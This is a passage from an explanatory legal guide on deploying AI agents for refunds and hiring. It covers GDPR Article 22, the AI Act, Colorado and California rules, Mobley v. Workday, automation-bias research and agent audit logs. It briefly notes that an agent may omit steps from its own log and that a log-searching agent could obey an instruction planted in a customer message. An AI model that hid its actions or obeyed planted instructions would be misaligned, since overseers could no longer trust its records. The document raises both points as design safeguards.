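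| United States | A customer who relies on the federal law on equal rights to make contracts must prove intent | The Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable modifications, but courts disagree on whether it covers a shop with only a website |

A European customer whom the filter refused because of her dialect would have to show that it disadvantages people of her ethnic origin, and a test like the one above could supply the evidence. In the United States the same figures would not prove intent, although a retailer that measured the gap and left the filter unchanged would be in a weaker position. The better fix is to have the filter judge what customers are asking for instead of the words they use. Passing the stopped messages to staff helps, but those customers still wait longer than others.

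### "Do not mention refunds unless asked"

Suppose a manager adds this sentence to the system prompt because the agent has been offering refunds to customers who would have accepted a replacement. The purpose is reasonable, but whether the instruction is lawful depends on the customer's situation.

| Customer | What the agent does under the instruction | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper comparing two lamps | Describes the lamps | Lawful, if the checkout gives the legally required information |
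| A customer in Ohio whose lamp will ship two weeks late | Gives her the new date | Unlawful, unless the retailer offers the refund by another route |
| A customer in Germany who writes on the fifth day, "It doesn't suit the room" | Suggests a different shade | Risky, because she can withdraw and the reply diverts her |
| A customer in Leeds whose lamp arrived broken | Offers a 10% voucher | Probably a misleading omission |

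The Ohio case fails the test for required speech. An FTC rule on mail, internet and telephone orders requires a seller that cannot ship on time to offer the buyer, without being asked, a choice between accepting the delay and cancelling for a prompt refund. The instruction tells the agent to do the opposite. The retailer could still comply by sending the offer in an automatic email.

In the German case, the agent should mention the withdrawal function, because the customer's message suggests that she may want to return the lamp, and answering only with alternatives makes her right of withdrawal harder to use. The agent does not have to explain all of consumer law in every message, since the retailer should have explained this right before she bought. If the retailer did not, the 14-day withdrawal period can extend by up to a year.

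The Leeds customer has 30 days to reject a faulty lamp and get her money back. If Lumi answers "What can you do about this?" by offering only a voucher, she may believe that the voucher is all she can have, even if every word of the answer is true. The CMA's phrase about what agents do not say closely describes this case, and in its guidance on customer service the CMA adds that a business must not make rights difficult to exercise. The FTC's test would give much the same result if the retailer's policy promised Americans a refund for broken goods.

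The word "asked" could lead to discrimination. A customer who writes "refund" gets one, while a customer who writes "can y'all make this right?" or asks in halting English may get a voucher. If 300 customers a month accept a $10 voucher when they were entitled to $85, the retailer keeps $22,500 a month, which a regulator could demand that it pay back.

The American laws on reviews, the SEC and labour do not apply to this sentence, because it does not stop anyone from talking to outsiders. Adding "and do not let customers complain about refunds in reviews" would change that.

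A better instruction keeps the manager's purpose: "Do not open a conversation by offering a refund. If a customer reports a fault, a late delivery or a wish to cancel or return, tell her every remedy she is entitled to, including a refund, before you suggest anything else." The retailer shouldn't rely on the model to determine which remedies apply. The order records contain the customer's country, the delivery date and any delay, so ordinary code can select a lawyer-approved paragraph and add it to the reply.

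Before launch, a tester can write 100 complaints without the word "refund", in several varieties of English, and count how many replies mention a refund when the customer is entitled to one. The retailer should repeat the count whenever someone edits the prompt. If the count falls, the retailer needs to correct the prompt that day, because the CMA warns that a business that does not act quickly on such a problem may break the law.

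## Limiting decisions about people

Suppose the retailer opens a warehouse and receives 300 job applications a day. It buys an agent that reads and scores each application and recommends an interview or a rejection. The retailer could let its recruiters decide with the recommendations as advice, let the agent decide subject to an employee's approval, or let the agent send rejections itself. Lenders face the same choice about loans, insurers about claims and employers about dismissals.

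The model provider may rule out the last option, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies require human review of many such decisions. Having a human reviewer does not remove every legal duty. Some laws apply only if no person was really involved, but others apply whenever the agent's output affects the result.

### Decisions by software alone in the EU and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online credit refusals and recruitment without human intervention as examples. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats the article as a prohibition, so a business can breach it even if nobody objects. The article makes exceptions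 for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The retailer would struggle to use these exceptions. An applicant who needs a job is hardly free to refuse consent. In joint guidelines from 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need automated shortlisting. But the retailer gets 300 applications a day, so it would take more than two months to receive 20,000.

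Article 22 still applies when a human reviewer approves everything. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

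The Court of Justice extended the article to some recommendations in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lose protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

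After *SCHUFA*, whether the retailer's agent "only recommends" depends on how recruiters use its scores. If they reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score probably counts as the decision, and a vendor that calculates it may also have duties under Article 22.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every calculation would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

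A language model's own account of its reasons is a poor basis for such an explanation, because the model writes it after scoring the applicant, and it may not match what produced the score. The retailer could instead have the agent extract facts, such as whether an applicant holds a forklift licence and how long she has worked in a warehouse, and have ordinary code calculate the score from them. The retailer could then tell a rejected applicant that six more months of experience would have earned her an interview.

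The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which permit most significant decisions by software alone if the business tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as the information about health and ethnic origin that applications often contain. The retailer could therefore let the agent reject British applicants by itself only if it kept such data out of the decision. It would still have to comply with the Equality Act.

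### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will cover the retailer's agent even if it only recommends. Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also lists systems that help decide on promotion and dismissal, assess creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but not those that profile people. Scoring an applicant on her work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

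Articles 14 and 26 divide the duty of oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, and tell employees and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties start on 2 December 2027. The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, so the retailer may not add an interview tool that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, even if a person reviews the scores.

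### Colorado and California

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an operator to give notice before using such a system. After a decision against someone, the operator has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and how the system was used. The person can then ask the operator to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to provide a meaningful human review.

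The statute defines that review more precisely than European law does. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task. She must consider the available primary evidence, know enough about the system's inputs, limits and main factors to understand the output, and not default to that output. The Colorado Attorney General published draft rules in August, summarised by the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), that would also require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and protected from pressure by managers. The rules would bar her from using another automated decision tool to help with the review.

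The draft rules offered two tests of whether an output "materially influences" a decision. Under the second, if a knowledgeable person analysed other information and the output played a significantly smaller role, the operator could argue that the Act does not apply. Real review could reduce the retailer's duties in Colorado too. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) gave a hearing date of 26 October, and the office must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the Act, but in July National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the January date.

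Two of the Act's exclusions are useful to the retailer. The Act does not cover an agent that summarises applications without producing a score, ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome. It also does not cover a customer-service agent if nobody intends or configures it for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using its output for them. The retailer should write that policy even though its refund agent never assesses anyone for credit.

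Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's notice and review duties, and until 2030 the office must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation. People can still sue for discrimination under other laws. In those cases, the Act voids any contract term that makes a vendor or an operator pay for the other's discriminatory acts. A vendor could not use a "solely responsible" clause to pass on damages for its own discrimination, and the retailer's indemnity could not cover damages for the retailer's own discrimination.

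California has separate rules for automated decisions in general and for dismissals. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, businesses subject to the state's privacy act must give notice before use, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception to the opt-out covers hiring tools that work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

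SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, it may not use the output unless a person corroborates it. The employee must receive written notice when she learns of the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

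One weakness of the duty to corroborate is that the statute lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it. Suppose the retailer's agent recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded half the normal number of parcels. The scanner records will support the recommendation even if the scanner was faulty. A careful employer would also ask the packer and her supervisor.

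In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, which also required advance notice, over what he called "unfocused notification requirements", according to HR Dive. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards, but employers covered by the privacy regulations still have to follow those.

| Law | Decisions covered | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Avoid them unless an exception applies, and then offer human intervention | 25 May 2018 |
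| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person, hear her and offer human intervention | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hiring, management of workers, credit, life and health insurance, even if the system only recommends | Build in oversight and assign competent people with authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's Act | Employment, credit, insurance, housing, education, health care and public benefits, if the output materially influences the decision | Give notice, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer correction and review | 1 January 2027 |
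| California's privacy regulations | Employment, credit, housing, education and health care, if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Give notice, explain and, with exceptions, allow an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Have a person corroborate the output, and notify the employee | 1 July 2027 |

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used software, and discrimination law applies to automated decisions as it does to others.

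### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of discrimination law in this area is a 2023 lawsuit against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

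Mobley's new complaint called Workday an employment agency or, failing that, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment-agency theory but accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, and she relied heavily on how much the software decided. One rejection had reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

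The judge dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The remaining theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing civil rights law on this theory. His order does not stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley from relying on it.

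In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective, a group whose members must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who, since 24 September 2020, applied for jobs through Workday's platform and were denied employment recommendations, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday said its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports. Judge Lin held that the plaintiffs had alleged one unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that common evidence could show whether it harmed older applicants, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. More than 15,000 people have since joined the collective.

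The case is still some way from trial. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed, although many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs elsewhere. They allege that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, 2026). In the latest reported ruling, in early July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit over whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

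On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse to certify broader classes, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that quotes the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the collective's members, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

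Both *SCHUFA* and *Mobley* depended partly on how much the people who received the scores decided for themselves. A vendor whose customers really review its recommendations has a better argument that it is not their agent, so vendors will probably require such review in their contracts. Holding a vendor liable does not make the employer immune, because discrimination law still applies to the employer's own decisions.

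### How far reviewers follow a recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The résumés were matched for quality and suggested race through names and affinity group memberships. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even some who thought the recommendations poor were influenced by them. The participants were not recruiters who had to work with the people they chose, so the figure may not carry over to real hiring. The study still shows that a person who makes the final decision can reproduce most of a system's bias.

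Training and experience only partly protect people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

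A reviewer might defer to a junior recruiter's recommendations as much as to an agent's. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people in all, including civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The agent's errors could do more harm, however, because it may repeat the same one across thousands of applications.

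Reviewers rely less on an AI's bad advice if they have to think about the case first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs with 199 participants. Designs that made people think, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. The retailer could hide the score until the recruiter has read the application and entered her own view.

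### One reviewer and 300 recommendations

Suppose the retailer assigns one recruiter to approve the agent's 300 daily recommendations. She has six hours, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The table estimates how long a proper review would take, assuming a 500-word application and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Open the application and the job's requirements | 10 seconds |
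| Read the application | 125 seconds |
| Check the agent's reasons against it | 45 seconds |
| Decide and record why | 30 seconds |
| Total | 210 seconds |

She runs out of time about halfway through reading. None of the laws above sets a minimum review time, and a short review is not automatically a sham. She might reject 200 applications in 30 seconds each because the job requires a forklift licence and those applicants have none, which would leave 2.6 minutes for each of the others. But if the agent chooses which applications are easy enough for a 30-second review, its worst errors may be among them.

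If the reviewer spends only 72 seconds on each case, her review probably fails in every legal system that sets a standard for its quality. Under Article 22 she has not considered all the relevant data, so a regulator could treat the rejections as solely automated, and British law would probably lead to the same result. In California she has not analysed the other relevant information, so the privacy regulations apply. Under the AI Act, a deployer that gives her about a third of the time she needs would struggle to argue that it has given her the necessary support.

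Colorado, by contrast, requires meaningful review only when a rejected applicant asks for it. If the agent rejects 240 people a day and 5% ask, the retailer needs to do 12 reviews a day, preferably by someone other than the recruiter. At 15 minutes each, they take three hours. The recruiter's 72-second approvals would still not meet Colorado's definition of meaningful review, and under the draft rules they would be poor evidence that the agent had no material influence.

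Besides time, the recruiter needs information and the power to overrule the agent. An approval gate pauses the agent, but if its screen shows her only a score and a name, she cannot judge the score or the applicant. She needs the application itself, the reasons behind the score and the agent's known weaknesses, such as a tendency to mark down applicants with career breaks. She must also be able to overrule the agent without a manager's permission. If rejecting a recommendation takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, or if her manager ranks recruiters by speed, she has that power formally but not in practice.

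The retailer should also measure how often she overrules the agent. If she does so in three of 300 cases a day, or 1%, the agent could be excellent, or she could be approving its recommendations without really checking them. To find out, the retailer can have a second recruiter decide 200 past applications without seeing the recommendations. If he disagrees with the agent on 24 of them, or 12%, a reviewer using similar judgement would have overruled it about 36 times a day. Recruiters also disagree with each other, so the retailer should have a third recruiter decide the same 200 applications before attributing the whole 12% to the agent's errors.

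The retailer can also plant invented applications with wrong recommendations among the real ones. If the recruiter corrects 80 of 200 planted errors in a month, she misses 60% of them. The retailer should count the errors separately for applicants of different ages and backgrounds where the law allows, since the overall rate could hide a pattern like the one alleged in *Mobley*.

One recruiter can properly review about 100 applications a day at 210 seconds each, so the retailer needs three recruiters to review all 300. If it can't pay for them, it could close the advertisement sooner, or have the agent only summarise applications and let recruiters read the originals of those they are about to reject. In the United Kingdom, it could let the agent decide alone and provide the safeguards openly. Its worst option is to keep one recruiter and record all 300 decisions a day as human, because a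 regulator would see from the timestamps how long each one took.

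## Recording what the agent does

An agent log is the file in which software records each step as the agent works. Often no other evidence shows what a limit did. The timestamps that would show a recruiter's 72-second reviews exist only if software records them, and the same applies to evidence of blocked refunds, promises and logins. The log also contains customers' messages and details of employees' work, so several laws restrict what an operator may put in it and how long the operator may keep it.

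### Why a check needs a record

Suppose an auditor asks the retailer to prove that its refund limit worked last year. The payment system shows that no order received more than $150 without an approval. That would be true if the engine had blocked 300 larger refunds, but also if someone had switched it off in March and the model happened to propose nothing larger afterwards. The payment system does not record blocked refunds because no money moves, so the retailer can tell the two cases apart only if the engine keeps its own record.

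The engine should also record the refunds it allows, because a log of blocks alone would not show refunds that bypassed the engine. If the payment system lists 6,000 refunds in a month and the log holds 5,988 allowed refunds, 12 reached customers by a route that the engine does not cover.

Kaptein and colleagues propose storing everything that went into each decision, along with the score, the engine's response and the version of the policy in force, so that an auditor can rerun the rule. The record must contain the facts the engine used at the time. Suppose the engine held a $60 refund because the order had already received a $100 refund, and an employee later cancelled the earlier refund. An auditor who reran the rule on current figures would wrongly conclude that the engine had malfunctioned.

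The engine should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own record can leave things out. The engine should write each entry before it releases the payment, and refuse the payment if it cannot write the entry. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone later alters an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry, which exposes the tampering.

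### What an entry holds

The table shows the entry for that $60 refund.

| Field | Example | What it lets a reader establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | C-20418, 3 March, 14:02:11 | Which steps belong together, and their order |
| Input | The customer's message and the order record | What information the model had |
| Proposed action | Refund $60 on order 7731 | What the model tried to do |
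| Rule and facts | Refund rule, version 12; $100 already refunded; limit $150 | Why the engine held the refund |
| Result | Held for approval; reason returned to the model | What happened next |
| Approver | Employee 14, 14:20, total of $160, with a copy of the screen | Who agreed, to what, and on what information |
| Versions | Exact model name, prompt 31, tool list 8 | What had changed since the agent last behaved differently |

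Operators often neglect the last row. Kaptein and colleagues suggest hashing the agent's definition when the operator registers it, and comparing that hash with one of the running version at the start of each task. If an employee edits the prompt without registering the change, the hashes differ and the engine can refuse to start the agent.

An entry like this covers only one agent. Suppose the service agent tells a warehouse agent "table damaged, send replacement", and the warehouse agent ships a $600 table. One log shows a message sent and the other shows an instruction carried out, but neither shows that anyone checked the claim. An opinion article in Observer describes the same gap in a hypothetical case involving a diagnosis, a prescription and a pharmacy, where each company can use its own record to show it was not at fault, but no record shows what went wrong in the handover.

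The agent that delegated the work also has to get information back, and Kaptein and colleagues call how much an open problem. At a minimum, they would report the sensitivity of the data the second agent touched and any information barriers it triggered. The retailer's two agents should also share a case number. The sender should record the exact message, and the receiver should record what arrived and which facts it checked itself. The message should state the amount of any approval, so that the warehouse agent cannot treat approval of a $300 refund as permission to ship a $600 table.

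### Duties to keep records

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Article 26, a deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty will cover the retailer's hiring agent from December 2027 but not its refund agent. If a vendor holds the logs, the deployer may have none to keep, and it will need the audit clause in the vendor contract to get records it can show a regulator.

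Other laws often require longer periods.

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employment rules, for employers with 15 or more staff | Applications and other hiring records | One year, or until a discrimination charge is resolved |
| California's civil rights regulations | The same, expressly including data from automated decision systems | Four years |
| US federal credit rules | Consumers' credit applications | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
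| US rules for brokers | Communications about the business | Three years |
| EU rules for investment firms | Telephone calls and electronic messages about client orders | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks |

Most of these rules predate AI agents, but they cover records by type, whatever produced them. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the broker has to keep the email as if an employee had written it.

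### Duties to collect less

The EU's GDPR, by contrast, lets an operator collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep that data in identifiable form only while the purpose lasts. Possible use in a future lawsuit is too vague a purpose to justify keeping 40,000 conversations a month indefinitely.

Customers can also ask the retailer to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It may keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. If a customer in Madrid asks the retailer to delete everything, it can keep the refund entry it must keep for its accounts, but it should delete the conversation unless there is a dispute.

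That is easier if the retailer stores decisions and messages separately. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a two-tier log, in which auditors can read a permanent record of decisions while the messages stay under stricter controls, for use only when someone investigates an incident. In the EU, however, the decision records need a deletion date too, because an order number still identifies a customer.

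Logs also show what employees do, such as how long each approver spent on a case. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether his employer told him in advance how closely it would monitor him. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff. Private employers in the United States have more freedom, although New York requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. The retailer can measure whether its recruiter is really reviewing cases, but it should tell her beforehand and keep the figures from any manager who might rank staff by speed.

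### When the vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Suppose the retailer's agent talks on the telephone through a vendor's voice service. US federal law generally lets one party to a call record it, but California and about ten other states require everyone's consent.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) of 1967 forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties (section 632). It also forbids outsiders to wiretap a call or read a message in transit (section 631). A party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so the dispute is usually about whether the vendor is an outsider. Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) notes that a caller can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. If 500 Californians called in a month, their claims could reach $2.5 million.

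Gibbons Law Alert's *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* recounts *Ambriz v. Google*, in which people who had called Verizon, Hulu and other companies sued Google, which supplied the virtual agent that dealt with them. Google compared its product to a tape recorder that its business customers used. ZwillGen describes two tests that California courts have applied to this argument. The "extension" test requires callers to allege that the vendor used their data for its own purposes, while the "capability" test requires only that the vendor could have done so.

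In February 2025 the court chose the capability test and refused to dismiss the claims. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) stresses that the mere potential to exploit the data was enough. The court did not decide whether Google had used anyone's conversation or broken the law, because a court assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

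Other judges have since let similar claims proceed:

- In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer sued the maker of an AI assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston also adopted the capability test, in August 2025.
- Otter.ai makes software that records and transcribes meetings. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the core wiretap claims against it, including a federal one, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Otter used conversations to develop its own models, Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note-Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* explains, and that allegation could meet even the stricter extension test.

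The capability test may not survive. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a website visitor could not sue in federal court over routine tracking that collected nothing embarrassing or private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article from the University of Maine's law school, predicts that defendants will now argue that the mere ability to misuse data is not an injury either. It expects the test to fall if a court sees no meaningful difference between the tracking software in *Popa* and software that transcribes calls. But Judge Lee found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations was a plausible injury. Plaintiffs who cannot show an injury in federal court can often still sue in state court. Holland & Knight (2026) describes this litigation as in its infancy, and *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026)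 reports that claims against ChatGPT and Grok raise similar questions.

The retailer's contract should forbid the vendor to use calls for anything except the retailer's service. That would help under the extension test, but under the capability test a court might still ask what the vendor's systems could do. Callers' consent protects the retailer better. Before recording starts, a fixed message can say: "An AI assistant will answer this call. We and our supplier record and transcribe it. To speak to a person without recording, press 2." The option has to work, or callers who object can only hang up.

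### When a court forbids deletion

OpenAI told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but she asked whether it could segregate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

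On 13 May 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even when a user had asked for the data to be deleted or a privacy law required its deletion.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used the models through OpenAI's API, which connects them to other companies' software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their data. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible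 to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

The order did not reconcile its command with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American order did not by itself excuse OpenAI from deleting a European user's chat, although the exception for legal claims might have. The parties resolved part of the conflict by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified, wherever the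 users were.

A court can order a company to give its logs to its opponents in a lawsuit. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats. He relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. In a motion for sanctions that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting chats after the May order and had to replace more than a million in the sample. OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated the order, according to Moreno's (2026) *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

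If the retailer's agent had run on OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement, its customers' messages would have been retained too. Any promise by the retailer to delete chats after 30 days would have become false, even though the retailer had done nothing to break it. A zero-retention agreement avoids this problem, but it leaves the retailer's own log as the only copy.

### Setting up the log

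Before it records anything, the retailer should decide what each field is for and leave out any field that has no purpose. It needs the amount already refunded to prove that the limit worked, but it doesn't need the customer's date of birth.

How long to keep a record depends on what it is for. In most American states a buyer has four years to sue over a sale, so the retailer might keep refund decisions that long. Card disputes usually arrive within about four months, so six months is enough for most chat transcripts. But a customer who sues in the second year over a promise the agent made may have a screenshot after the retailer has deleted its transcript. The retailer can reduce that risk if its refund decision records include any amount the agent announced.

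Software should remove card numbers and passwords before it writes an entry, and replace names with codes whose key it stores elsewhere. Too much redaction makes the record useless. OpenAI first produced its 20 million chats with 19 billion redactions, and the publishers' motion quotes Wang telling the company that the data was unusable. Someone who did not build the system should still be able to explain a blocked refund from the redacted entry.

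| Record | Purpose | Keep for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund decision, with approver and versions | Prove that the limit worked; answer claims | Four years | Finance staff and auditors |
| Chat text | Investigate errors and complaints | Six months | Two named complaints staff |
| Telephone recording | Check the transcript | 30 days | The same two |
| Time each approver spent | Test whether reviews are real | 90 days | The compliance manager, not the approver's own manager |
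| Hiring score, reasons and reviewer's decision | Explain and defend a rejection | Four years in California; in the EU, six months after rejection unless the applicant challenges it | Recruiters and the retailer's lawyer |

Nobody on the access list should be able to edit an entry, and the system should record who reads the messages. If staff use another agent to search the log, that agent should have no other tools, because it could still follow an instruction planted in an old customer message.

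Customers need to know about the log before they start typing. The retailer can extend the notice it already shows: "You are chatting with Lumi, an AI assistant acting for the shop. We keep chats for six months and refund records for four years, or longer if the law requires it. Our suppliers process them for us." This message can link to the fuller privacy notice that the GDPR requires.

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that matter to a dispute. American federal courts expect a company to start one when it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, without waiting for a judge's order, and can penalise a company that loses evidence because it took no reasonable steps to keep it. When a customer's lawyer writes about order 7731, a named employee should mark that order so that the deletion software skips it, and ask the vendor and the model provider to keep their copies. The employee should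 record the reason for the hold, review it every six months and lift it when the dispute ends. Holding one order instead of every chat lets the retailer still honour other customers' erasure requests.

Once a month, someone outside the team that runs the agent should pick 20 refunds from the payment system, find their log entries and rerun the rule on the recorded facts. The same person should then search for 20 chats past their deletion date, including in the backups and at the vendor. If any turn up that are not on hold, the notice is untrue.

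## Handling an instruction that would break the law

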